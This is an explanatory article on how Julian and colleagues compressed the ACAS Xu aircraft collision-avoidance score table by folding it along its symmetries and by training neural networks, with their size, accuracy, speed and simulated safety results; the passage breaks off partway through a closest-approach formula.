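# Kyle Julian's 2016 work on compressing ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables into neural networks

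## What is the ACAS Xu score table, and why did it need compressing?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and directs the pilot or autopilot to manoeuvre when other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and refined over decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to develop the ACAS X family of systems as its successor. The family includes ACAS Xa for large manned aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was flight-tested on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. Its standard, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020), is 1,935 pages long.

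ACAS X uses a very large table of numbers instead of the rules used by TCAS. In their 2016 paper *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kyle Julian, Jessica Lopez and colleagues set out to shrink the table ACAS Xu uses to choose its turns. Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer worked at Stanford University, Lopez and Jeffrey Brush at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Michael Owen at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The FAA sponsored the work.

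The case for dropping hand-written rules rests partly on the 2002 collision of two aircraft with TCAS over Überlingen, Germany. One crew had an instruction from TCAS to climb but descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The other crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew, but its rules did not allow for that situation. Engineers later patched the rule. Kochenderfer and his colleagues thought that such patches do not make the system robust, and that the logic should come from an optimisation that takes unlikely behaviour into account from the start.

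### How an optimisation ends in a table

ACAS X treats an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. Each state describes the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and the actions are the advisories the system can issue. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of moving to each possible next state, allowing for events such as a pilot responding slowly or an intruder changing course. It also assigns a reward or penalty to each transition.

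The penalties reflect the designers' priorities. The largest is for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) defines an NMAC as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Alerting the pilot carries a small penalty, since constant alerts disrupt safe flights and lead pilots to ignore them. A reversal, which is a change in the direction of an advisory during an encounter, also carries a penalty.

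"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything relevant from the past. This is why the ACAS Xu state includes the system's previous advisory. Without it, a reversal would be indistinguishable from a fresh alert.

Dynamic programming solves such a model by working backwards. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate it with a grid in which each column is a moment in time and each row a height relative to the intruder. In the last column, one square is a collision and has a heavy penalty, and the rest have none. The computer then moves one column back. For each square and each action, it averages the values of the squares that could come next, weighted by their probability, and subtracts the penalty for alerting if the action is an alert. The value of the best action becomes the value of the square, and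 the computer goes on to the next column back. In symbols:

Q_k(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · max_a′ Q_k−1(s′, a′)

Here Q_k(s, a) is the score of action a in state s with k steps to go, R is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty), and T is the probability of moving to state s′. Higher scores are better. The early ACAS X papers use the same recursion with costs and take the minimum, which only flips the signs.

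The method covers every possible path without listing them one by one. In an early ACAS X model for climbs and descents, the possible paths outnumbered the particles in the universe, yet Kochenderfer and colleagues solved the model in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The result took up about 300 MB.

Distances and speeds are continuous, but the computer needs a finite number of states. Designers therefore choose cut points along each variable, and every combination of cut points becomes one grid state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note the drawback that the number of grid states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten cut points per variable, six variables produce a million states and seven produce ten million.

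In return, the system on the aircraft only has to look up numbers once a second, because all the heavy computation happens on the ground. Regulators and manufacturers can also standardise and certify a table, and updating the system only requires loading a new table, without changing the code.

### Reading the ACAS Xu table

Julian and colleagues compressed the part of ACAS Xu that handles turns, though the system can also issue climbs and descents. Seven variables define a state. They are usually described in terms of the "ownship", the aircraft that carries the system, and the "intruder", the aircraft it must avoid.

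| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The distance, the two angles and the two speeds describe the encounter as seen from above. Only τ accounts for height. If τ is 60 seconds, the aircraft will stay at safely different heights for another minute, so a hard turn is rarely worth its penalty.

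The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (COC), which means no avoiding turn is needed, and four turns, to the left or right at either 1.5 or 3.0 degrees per second. Even the stronger turn is gentle, since an aircraft takes a minute to reverse course.

If the system had perfect sensors, it would choose its advisory by this rule:

a* = argmax_a Q(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int, τ, a_prev, a)

"Argmax" picks out the advisory a with the highest score. For example, an intruder might approach head-on at the same height, 12,000 feet away, when the previous advisory was COC. The measured values will almost never match the cut points exactly, so the system looks up the five scores at the nearest grid state. With invented numbers, the scores might be −9.0 for COC, −6.5 and −6.4 for the weak left and right turns, and −4.1 and −4.0 for the strong left and right turns. The strong right turn has the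 highest score, so the system issues that advisory. A second later, it has new measurements and the previous advisory is "strong right", so it looks up five scores in a different part of the table.

### Why the best advisory alone is not enough

Real sensors are noisy, and ACAS Xu never has one certain state to look up. An algorithm known as an unscented Kalman filter turns the measurements into a handful of possible states s⁽ⁱ⁾, each with a weight b(s⁽ⁱ⁾) for how likely it is. The system then adds up the scores across those states:

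a* = argmax_a Σ_i b(s⁽ⁱ⁾) Q(s⁽ⁱ⁾, a)

In their 2011 Lincoln Laboratory report, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos adopted this weighted rule from earlier research, where it is called QMDP. They rejected the obvious alternative, acting only on the most likely state, as too optimistic, because it ignores the danger even when safety is only slightly more likely. However, the weighted rule assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step, and it tends to do badly in problems where some actions are worth taking mainly for the information they bring.

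Compression therefore has to preserve the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the filter gives a weight of 0.6 to a state in which the intruder passes safely and 0.4 to one in which it is on a collision course. The scores below are again invented, and the last column shows what a careless compression might do to the COC scores.

| | Left turn | COC, true score | COC, distorted score |
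|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder passes safely (weight 0.6) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision course (weight 0.4) | −3 | −20 | −4 |
| Weighted sum | −1.8 | −8.0 | −1.6 |

The true scores favor the left turn by a wide margin, but the distorted score makes COC the chosen advisory, so the aircraft flies on. The distorted table still has the right best advisory in each individual state, which is COC when the intruder passes safely and the left turn when it does not. A check that compared only the best advisory in each state would therefore miss the error.

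ACAS Xu also does other arithmetic on the scores. Each state in the table has room for only one intruder. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), a revised and extended version of the 2016 work, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen describe how the system handles several. It looks up five scores for each intruder separately, then either goes by the most threatening intruder or sums the scores and takes the advisory with the best total. It couldn't compute these sums if the table stored only the best advisory for each state. Scores can also be adjusted in flight. For example, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues describe corrections in ACAS Xa for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft that carry the system.

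### How large the table was

The table covers 120 million grid states. Each state has a score for each of five advisories, which makes 600 million scores, or 2.4 GB at four bytes per score. (Julian and colleagues mostly write "over 2GB", though they also mention reading 3.23 GB of uncompressed data from disk and do not explain the difference.) The table is this large mainly because it stores scores. A table of only the best advisory for each state would need about 45 MB, since three bits are enough to identify one of five options.

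The 2.4 GB table was already a reduced version. Dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which the developers shrank by a factor of 180 by removing grid states in regions where the scores change smoothly and a coarser grid loses little. That factor implies a full table of about 430 GB. Julian and colleagues report that this downsampling had only a minor effect on the quality of decisions, and they call the reduced table the "original table". They use it as the baseline for all their later comparisons, so a compressed version that differs from it is not necessarily further from the full solution than the reduced table is.

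An ordinary computer in 2016 could easily store the 2.4 GB table, but the developers wanted ACAS Xu to run on older equipment that was already certified. Aviation authorities have to approve the computers that run safety-critical functions, and approval of new hardware is slow and expensive, so requiring a new computer would have delayed the system. Julian and colleagues wrote in their 2018 paper that there is no formal size limit for the older equipment, but that a representation under 120 MB, a twentieth of the original table's size, would be sufficient.

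Ordinary file compression would not have helped. Formats like JPEG2000 make a file smaller to store and send, but the computer has to unpack the table to its full size before using it. The system could not unpack only the region it needed, because several intruders could require several regions at once. For this reason, the 2018 paper requires the whole table to be in memory. It also requires the system to handle up to 30 intruders, each with several possible states, within one second. The replacement therefore had to be small while in use and quick to consult at any point.

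### What had worked for ACAS Xa

The developers had faced a milder form of the problem before. In *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Kochenderfer and Monath (2013) worked on a collision avoidance table with ten possible advisories, of which only 6.6 on average were available in each state. (An order to climb harder, for instance, makes sense only after an order to climb.) They used 534 MB to store just the available scores, in one block per state, with an index of where each block begins and a list of the advisories it covers.

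They then cut each score from 32 bits to 16 (half precision), which halves the space for scores. Next, they sorted the scores within each block and removed duplicate blocks, so that states with the same scores shared one copy. Sorting creates more duplicates because two states may have the same scores attached to different advisories. A separate list records which score belongs to which advisory. LZMA, a general-purpose compression method, made the data smaller still, but with it the system could not look up an arbitrary state directly in real time. In simulation, Kochenderfer and Monath found that compression had a negligible effect on safety and the other measures of performance.

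This "block compression" was adequate for ACAS Xa, which issues only climbs and descents. The ACAS Xu table was harder to compress. Half precision would shrink it from 2.4 GB to 1.2 GB, still ten times the target, so removing duplicate blocks would have to shrink it by another factor of ten. Leaving out unavailable advisories would save nothing, because the table has a score for all five advisories in every state.

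The tables probably differ in size because of the manoeuvres they advise. A climb hardly changes how an encounter looks from above, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos could split the problem into a part that the advisory controls and a part that it does not, and solve each with fewer variables. The ACAS Xa table that Jeannin and colleagues examined consists of two sub-tables, with about 0.7 million and 38 million points. A turn changes the distance and both angles together, which makes them hard to separate, and ACAS Xu keeps all seven variables in a single grid.

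According to the 2018 paper, block compression could not shrink that grid enough. The 2016 paper describes two other methods: folding the table along its symmetries, and training a neural network to compute the scores so that the aircraft would not have to store them.

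## How did the paper compress the table?

### Folding the table

Julian and colleagues call the folding method "origami compression". It first cuts the score table into 25 smaller tables, one for each pair of previous and current advisory. One of these has the scores for a strong left turn when the previous advisory was COC. Each small table covers the other six variables and has 24 million scores.

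Many of these tables turn out to resemble each other after the subtraction of a baseline that does not depend on τ. For each combination of the other five variables, the algorithm finds the lowest score across all values of τ, stores it in an offset table Q̄, and subtracts it from the scores:

Q̄_i(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int) = min_τ Q_i(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int, τ)

Q̃_i = Q_i − Q̄_i

The remainder Q̃ records how far the score rises above its lowest value as τ changes. With invented numbers for a single geometry, two of the 25 tables might look like this:

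| | τ = 0 s | τ = 20 s | τ = 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left after COC | −9.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 |
| Strong left after weak left | −8.5 | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| Remainder, the same for both | 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The two rows of scores have no number in common, but one copy of the remainder serves for both.

Real remainders rarely match exactly, so the algorithm needs a measure of how far apart two tables are:

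d_ij = σ_ij / ((r_i + r_j) / 2)

Here σ_ij is the standard deviation of the absolute differences between matching entries in the two remainder tables, and r_i is the range of the entries in table i. Dividing by the average range puts every pair of tables on the same scale. The standard deviation measures only how much the differences vary, so two tables that differed by the same amount everywhere would have a distance of zero. The earlier subtraction mostly prevents this by making the lowest value in every remainder table zero for each geometry.

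The system puts two tables in the same group if the distance between them is below a chosen tolerance ε, and it stores one table for each group. A larger ε produces fewer groups but larger errors. However, table A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are more than ε apart. Julian and colleagues do not explain how they grouped the tables in such cases, or how they chose which table to store for each group.

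The algorithm also looks for left-right symmetry. A left turn away from an intruder on the right should score about the same as a right turn away from an intruder on the left. Reversing the signs of θ and ψ produces the mirror image of an encounter:

Q̃*_i(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int, τ) = Q̃_i(ρ, −θ, −ψ, v_own, v_int, τ)

The algorithm measures the distance from each table to the mirror images of the others, and merges those that are close enough.

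Julian and colleagues got 15 groups at 0.0003, the strictest tolerance they tried. They do not list which tables merged, but symmetry alone could explain the number, since the 20 tables for turns would form 10 pairs and the five for COC would stay separate. Tolerances of 0.002 and 0.003 gave eight and seven groups, and at 0.03 a single table replaced all 25.

The compressed version consists of the group tables, the 25 offset tables, and a short index that links each pair of advisories to its group. To recover a score, the system finds the group in the index, reads the remainder from that group's table (reversing the two angles if the table is a mirror image), and adds the offset. The algorithm never merges the offset tables, so the total size can't fall below theirs, however loose the tolerance. Folding the whole table took 92 seconds on a Windows computer, including 55 seconds to read the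 data from disk.

### Replacing the table with a network

For the second method, Julian and colleagues used a deep neural network, so the aircraft has to store only the network's parameters.

A network of this kind consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together, and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies an activation function, in this case the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a whole layer:

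x_(i+1) = ReLU(W_i x_i + b_i), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Suppose a unit receives the inputs 0.4 and −0.2, with weights of 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 0.3, which the unit passes on. With a bias of −0.5, the sum would be −0.3 and the unit would pass on zero. The last layer has no ReLU step because scores can be negative.

Each ReLU unit adds a crease to the network's output, which is a continuous surface made of many flat pieces. Without ReLU, the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and the network could represent only a flat surface. In their 2018 revision, Julian and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the size of each layer, which is a reason to prefer a deep network to a shallow, wide one.

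The 2016 network has seven inputs, six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and five outputs, one for each advisory, so a single pass produces all five scores. The early hidden layers are larger than the later ones, an arrangement borrowed from networks that classify images. The team aimed for about 600,000 parameters, or one for every thousand scores in the table, so that the network would take up only a few megabytes. They tried between three and seven hidden layers and found that going beyond six brought little improvement.

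Training starts with random parameters. The computer runs a batch of grid states through the network, compares the output with the table's scores, and calculates a "loss", a single number that measures how bad the errors are. It then works out how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. Julian and colleagues tested five methods for choosing the steps and picked AdaMax, which reduced the loss fastest without getting stuck and needed little tuning.

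Before training, Julian's team rescaled the inputs and scores to have a mean of zero and a range of one. Each batch contained 65,536 grid states, so one pass through the table took about 1,800 batches. The team made 1,200 passes, reshuffling the data each time, for a total of about 2.2 million updates to the network. Training took four days on a machine with four graphics processors.

### Training and testing on the same states

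Julian and colleagues trained the network on every grid state and measured its errors on the same states. Machine-learning researchers normally hold back part of their data to test how a model handles cases that were not in its training set.

A perfect fit to the training data is the goal here, although fitting too closely is usually a serious mistake. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) took the same approach to simplified, open-source tables modelled on ACAS X. They point out that the aim is to compress a known, finite function, not to predict unseen data.

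Errors measured this way apply only to the grid states. Between them, the original table uses the nearest grid state, but the ACAS Xu network computes new scores from the measured values. The network could therefore match the table at two neighbouring grid states and still give a different advisory between them. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each measurement to the nearest grid state before running the network. This makes their check complete but loses the network's smoother output between grid states.

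Before the developers thinned it out, the full table had scores for many of these in-between states, which could have been compared with the network's output. Julian and colleagues report no such comparison in 2016 or 2018. Their evidence of how the network behaves between grid states comes from simulated encounters, which sample many situations but cannot cover all of them.

### A loss that protects the ranking

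The usual loss for fitting numbers is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. When Julian and colleagues trained networks with it, the networks produced accurate scores but often the wrong advisory. In many grid states the best two advisories have nearly the same score, so a small error can swap their order.

Suppose the best advisory has a true score of −1.0 and the next best has −1.2. The table below compares two predictions in which both scores are off by 0.15.

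| | Best advisory (true score −1.0) | Next best (true score −1.2) | Sum of squared errors | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | −1.15 | −1.05 | 0.045 | 1.125 |
| Prediction B | −0.85 | −1.35 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Predictions A and B have the same squared error, but A reverses the ranking, so the aircraft would get the wrong advisory. B keeps the ranking and only exaggerates the gap.

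The asymmetric loss in the last column separates them. If e is the predicted score minus the true score, the loss is:

- 4c · e² if the best advisory's score is too low
- c · e² if another advisory's score is too high
- e² for errors in the harmless direction

The table uses c = 10 for illustration. (The 2016 text describes the loss in terms of costs, where lower is better, so "too high" and "too low" are the other way round there.)

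The factor of four compensates for every state having one best advisory and four others. With equal factors, raising all five scores by the same amount would incur four heavy penalties, while lowering them all would incur only one, so training would tend to push every score down.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives an explicit formula for a later version of the loss, with c set to 40. This version replaces e² with e² + |e| for errors in the harmful direction. The squared term flattens out near zero, so on its own it does little to correct a very small error, even one that swaps two nearly equal advisories. The slope of |e| doesn't shrink with the error, so the added term keeps pushing small errors toward zero.

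Julian and colleagues measured the effect of the asymmetric loss in 2016 by taking all the grid states where the table gives a particular advisory and counting how often the network gives the same one. With ordinary squared error, the network preserved turn advisories 72–74% of the time. Changing only the loss raised this to 90–94%.

The loss also has a side effect, which Julian and colleagues describe in their 2018 paper. It penalizes scores that are too high for the best advisory, or too low for the others, less than errors in the opposite direction, so it widens the gap between them. This would not matter if ACAS Xu only picked the highest score, but the system also adjusts the scores in flight. After a strong turn, for instance, it lowers the scores for COC and weak turns so that the alert does not end too early. This adjustment enlarged the region of strong alerts as intended with the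 original table, but changed it less with the network because the adjustment was often too small to overcome the wider gap.

To fix this, they applied the adjustments to the table first, then treated whichever advisory came out best as the best advisory when calculating the loss. The network trained this way matched the adjusted table more closely. Widened gaps could also affect the weighted sums that ACAS Xu uses when its sensors are uncertain, because an exaggerated preference in one possible state can outweigh a correct but smaller one in another.

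### The price of keeping the scores

A network trained only to pick the best advisory would not need this compromise. The standard loss for that task, categorical cross-entropy, is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Julian and colleagues rejected it because it ignores the sizes of the scores.

Later work suggests that keeping the scores makes the task harder. Christensen and colleagues used the simplified tables to train some networks to learn the scores and others to learn only the best advisory. Among smaller networks, learning only the best advisory reduced the median share of grid states with a wrong answer by at least a factor of ten. However, they describe the loss for their score-learning networks as mean squared error, so the comparison does not test the asymmetric loss. They also note that an earlier study, which used a wider network, found the opposite.

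A neural network may not be necessary if the scores can be left out. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) used a later and larger set of ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input that stores branches leading to the same answers only once. Because the advisories form large connected regions, many branches can be shared. The diagrams reproduced the best advisory in every grid state and took up 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each previous advisory, compared with 944 MB for each table. But they do not contain the scores, so they cannot handle several intruders. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger.

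### Why not something simpler?

The 2016 paper compares the network only with origami compression. In 2018, Julian and colleagues also considered standard methods for fitting a function to data.

Linear regression, which predicts each score as a weighted sum of the inputs, had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 17.9, in the same units as the scores. The standard deviation of the scores in the table is about the same, so linear regression did hardly better than predicting the average score everywhere. Julian's team ruled out support vector machines, another common method, without trying them because their computing time grows at least with the square of the number of examples, and the table has 120 million.

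Decision trees were the most serious alternative. A decision tree compares one variable with a threshold, follows one of two branches, and repeats until it reaches a "leaf", which stores the average scores of the grid states that end up there. Deeper trees are more accurate but use more memory.

| Method | RMSE of scores | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 17.9 | not reported |
| Decision trees up to 100 MB | above 3.0 | above 6% |
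| Neural network, 2.4 MB | 0.923 | 2.02% |

Policy error is the share of grid states in which the compressed version's best advisory differs from the table's. Only the largest trees, which took up more than 100 MB, had smaller errors than the network. Trees are poorly suited to this table because each leaf covers a box-shaped region with constant scores, so a tree can follow a slope or a diagonal boundary only in small steps, while a ReLU network can represent both directly.

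The comparison of policy errors slightly favors the network, because the tree-building method had no equivalent of the asymmetric loss and did not factor in which advisory ranked first. The network's lead is just as clear in RMSE, which does not have this problem. Its RMSE was less than a third of any tree's up to 100 MB, at a fraction of the size.

The network's policy error of 2.02% is an average over all grid states, most of which are easy. The network gets at least 6% of the turn advisories wrong, so the average can be this low only if clear of conflict (COC) is the best advisory in at least about two-thirds of the states. The errors are therefore concentrated in the states where the table's best advisory is a turn.

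## What did compression save, and what did it cost in accuracy and speed?

The neural network used a thousandth of the original table's memory and chose the same best advisory in about 98% of grid states. Origami compression could copy the table more faithfully, but it saved far less memory. Julian and colleagues tested four origami-compressed versions in 2016, one for each tolerance ε. The percentages below are shares of grid states where the advisories rank differently than in the original table.

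| Version | Size (MB) | Best advisory changed | Best two changed | Any ranking changed | Lookup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2,400 | – | – | – | 1× |
| Origami, ε = 0.0003 (15 stored tables) | 812.6 | 0.34% | 7.33% | 18.35% | about 1.3× |
| Origami, ε = 0.002 (8 tables) | 492.6 | 0.36% | 7.52% | 18.59% | about 1.3× |
| Origami, ε = 0.003 (7 tables) | 446.9 | 5.98% | 13.69% | 26.55% | about 1.3× |
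| Origami, ε = 0.03 (1 table) | 172.7 | 11.61% | 17.32% | 26.81% | about 1.3× |
| Neural network | 2.4 | 2.07% | 23.83% | 37.94% | about 100× |

Reducing the 15 stored tables to eight saved 320 MB, with a policy error of only 0.36%. Removing one more table saved another 46 MB but raised the error to 5.98%. Eight tables therefore seem a sensible stopping point, though they need about four times the 120 MB that older aircraft computers could hold. Even the single-table version exceeds 120 MB, and it gives poor advice when the aircraft are at different heights, recommending the same turns when τ is 60 seconds as when τ is zero.

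The network's policy error of 2.07% (2.02% in the 2018 revision) amounts to about 2.5 million grid states. The network did worse than every folded version at preserving the order of the lower-ranked advisories, because the asymmetric loss protects only the top-ranked one. The lower ranks matter when ACAS Xu adds up scores across states or intruders, since an advisory that always ranks second can have the best total.

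### How much of the saving came from folding?

The published sizes are not directly comparable, because the network's 2.4 MB assumes four bytes for each of its 600,000 parameters, whereas the origami sizes fit two bytes per number. Julian and colleagues do not state these byte counts, but they follow from arithmetic on the published figures.

Each remainder table has 24 million numbers. An offset table has no τ dimension, so its size is 24 million divided by the number of τ values in the grid. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists nine values for the later networks. If the 2016 table also had nine, each offset table would have 2.67 million numbers, and all 25 would have 66.7 million. A folded version with m stored remainder tables would then have (24m + 66.7) million numbers.

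| Stored tables (m) | Numbers (millions) | Size at two bytes each (MB) | Published size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 426.7 | 813.8 | 812.6 |
| 8 | 258.7 | 493.4 | 492.6 |
| 7 | 234.7 | 447.6 | 446.9 |
| 1 | 90.7 | 172.9 | 172.7 |

The match is within 0.2% in every row, counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. In the same units, the unfolded table would be 1,144 MB at two bytes per number. Folding alone shrank it by a factor of 1.4 at the strictest tolerance and 6.6 at the loosest, and the rest of the reduction came from lower precision. The offset tables alone take up 127 MB, so no tolerance could have brought the total under 120 MB.

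### Did the aircraft stay as safe?

Julian and colleagues simulated more than 1.5 million encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise, to test whether changed advisories in grid states matter in flight. They drew the encounters from a statistical model of the airspace and weighted each one by its likelihood.

| Version | NMAC probability | Alert probability | Reversal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
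| Original table | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.55485 | 0.007438 |
| Origami, ε = 0.0003 | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.55499 | 0.007447 |
| Origami, ε = 0.002 | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.55553 | 0.007729 |
| Origami, ε = 0.003 | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.65317 | 0.006794 |
| Origami, ε = 0.03 | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.62617 | 0.011789 |
| Neural network | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.53128 | 0.006903 |

The two strictest folded versions performed almost exactly like the table. At ε = 0.003, NMACs fell by 16%, but alerts rose by 18%. The single-table version had 13% more alerts and 58% more reversals than the original, with no gain in safety. Julian and colleagues conclude that both compression methods perform as well as the original table, but this overstates the single-table version's performance.

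The network improved on the table in all three measures. NMACs fell by 18%, alerts by 4% and reversals by 7%.

Julian and colleagues give no error bars. If all the encounters had equal weight, 1.5 million would include about 232 NMACs with the table and 191 with the network. Chance would typically shift the difference between these counts by about 20, so a gap of 41 is suggestive but not conclusive. The actual uncertainty could be larger or smaller, because the weights were unequal and both systems faced the same encounters.

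They also caution that the encounters focus on near misses. A system that alerts earlier is safer in a near miss, but it often gives more alerts when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway, so the fall in alerts might disappear in a broader sample of traffic.

### How a copy can beat its original

The network outperformed the table even though it was trained to imitate it. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's scores changing smoothly between grid states, whereas the table's scores jump from one grid state to the next.

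Suppose the grid has cut points at distances of 12,000 and 16,000 feet, with these invented scores:

| Distance | COC | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 ft | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| 16,000 ft | −1.0 | −1.5 |

As the intruder approaches, the table keeps using the scores for 16,000 feet until the distance falls below 14,000 feet, then recommends the turn. If the scores changed steadily between the two cut points, the left turn would start to score better than COC at 15,200 feet. With the aircraft closing at 600 feet per second, a smooth function would therefore alert two seconds earlier than the table. With other scores, a smooth function would alert later and avoid some needless alerts.

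In one simulated encounter, a small difference in timing affected the outcome. Both systems advised the ownship to turn left, but the network did so sooner. The aircraft using the table could not get clear in time, and the table then reversed the turn to send it behind the intruder, but too late to prevent an NMAC. The aircraft using the network passed in front of the intruder, and the network reversed its advisory near the end, which kept the ownship from turning too far and colliding.

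This explanation is plausible, but the simulations do not show how much of the improvement came from smoothness and how much from the network's other departures from the table. Julian and colleagues could have measured this by testing the original table with smoother interpolation, but they did not. If smoothness accounts for most of the improvement, a table could gain the same benefit by blending the scores of neighbouring grid states, although this would require more lookups.

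### The cost in speed

Reading a folded table takes about 30% longer than reading the original because the system has to look up both a remainder and an offset. The time does not double because the two tables share most of their variables, so the lookups can share some of the work.

In the 2016 tests, the network took 0.32 milliseconds to compute one set of scores, about 100 times as long as a table lookup. A library of optimised matrix routines reduced this to 0.077 milliseconds, roughly 24 times as long as a lookup. The 2018 revision gives 0.6 milliseconds, or 50 times as long as a lookup, and does not explain why its figures differ.

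ACAS Xu has to evaluate many states within each second. Julian and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an encounter with 30 intruders could require hundreds of passes through the network, including extra ones to predict how long an advisory will last. At 0.6 milliseconds each, 300 passes would take 0.18 seconds on a modern computer. An older processor that is six times slower would take 1.08 seconds and miss the one-second deadline.

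They first tried pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights on the assumption that these matter least. They removed 2% of the connections at a time and retrained the network after each cut. Other researchers had removed 90% of the connections in image-recognition networks without harm, but the ACAS Xu network could lose far fewer before its accuracy suffered. Removing 60% of them doubled both the policy error and the typical error in the scores. It could also make the network at most 2.5 times faster, far short of the factor of 50 needed, and the gain would be smaller in practice because a computer also has to keep track of which connections remain.

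### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues solved this by splitting the table by its nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and training a separate network on each of the 45 parts. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as the original network. ACAS Xu runs only one of them to evaluate a state, so the average time fell to 0.97 times the table's. Total storage stayed about the same as with the original network. Training also became easier, since each network took about two hours and four graphics processors could train all 45 in a day.

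The publicly available networks are slightly larger. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues about proving properties of neural networks, describes 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB, each with 300 hidden units in layers of 50. In 2026, Boniol and colleagues timed the public networks on a desktop computer. The networks averaged 1.6 microseconds per state, compared with 123 for their later and larger tables. The tests used random states, which probably slowed the tables because the processor could rarely reuse data in its fast memory. On four small embedded computers, the tables did not fit, and the networks averaged between 72 and 514 microseconds. Three hundred passes at the slowest of these averages would take about 0.15 seconds.

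Splitting the network removes τ from the input, so the system has to choose a network for one of the nine values of τ and cannot vary its scores smoothly between them. The networks also cannot learn from patterns that several parts of the table share.

### Why the small networks were less safe at first

By this time, the developers had revised the score table to reduce split advisories, in which the system advises a turn, declares the aircraft clear of conflict too soon, and then advises another turn. Julian and colleagues tested the revised table and the new networks in 10 million simulated encounters, and the first set of small networks did badly.

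| Version | NMAC probability | Alerts | Reversals | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| COC penalty removed from training | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Trained with online costs as well | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) were 25% more likely with the networks than with the table, and reversals were 76% more likely. Julian and colleagues did not test a single large network on the revised table, so it is unclear how much of these increases came from using smaller networks and how much from the new scores being harder to learn. They found two problems in the training and fixed them one at a time.

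The table has a penalty for COC to stop the system from ending an alert too early. It applies when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight. The COC score can be −15 or lower just inside this region and may be close to zero just outside it.

Most penalties in the table spread gradually to nearby states, because dynamic programming carries the danger of a future state back to the states that lead to it. This penalty doesn't spread, because once the system chooses COC, the previous advisory becomes COC and the penalty no longer applies. The scores therefore have a sharp cliff at the edge of the region. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate the cliff with a very steep slope. Fitting that slope uses up much of a small network's capacity and makes its scores less accurate elsewhere.

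The repair was to subtract the penalty from the training data and add it back after the network has computed its scores. This is possible because a short formula determines where the penalty applies. Taking the ownship's heading as the x direction, the intruder's velocity relative to the ownship is:

dx = v_int cos ψ − v_own

dy = v_int sin ψ

The time until the aircraft are closest, and their distance at that moment, are then:

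t = −(ρ cos θ · dx + ρ sin θ · dy) / (dx² + dy²)

d = √((ρ cos θ + t · dx)² + (ρ sin θ + t · dy)²)

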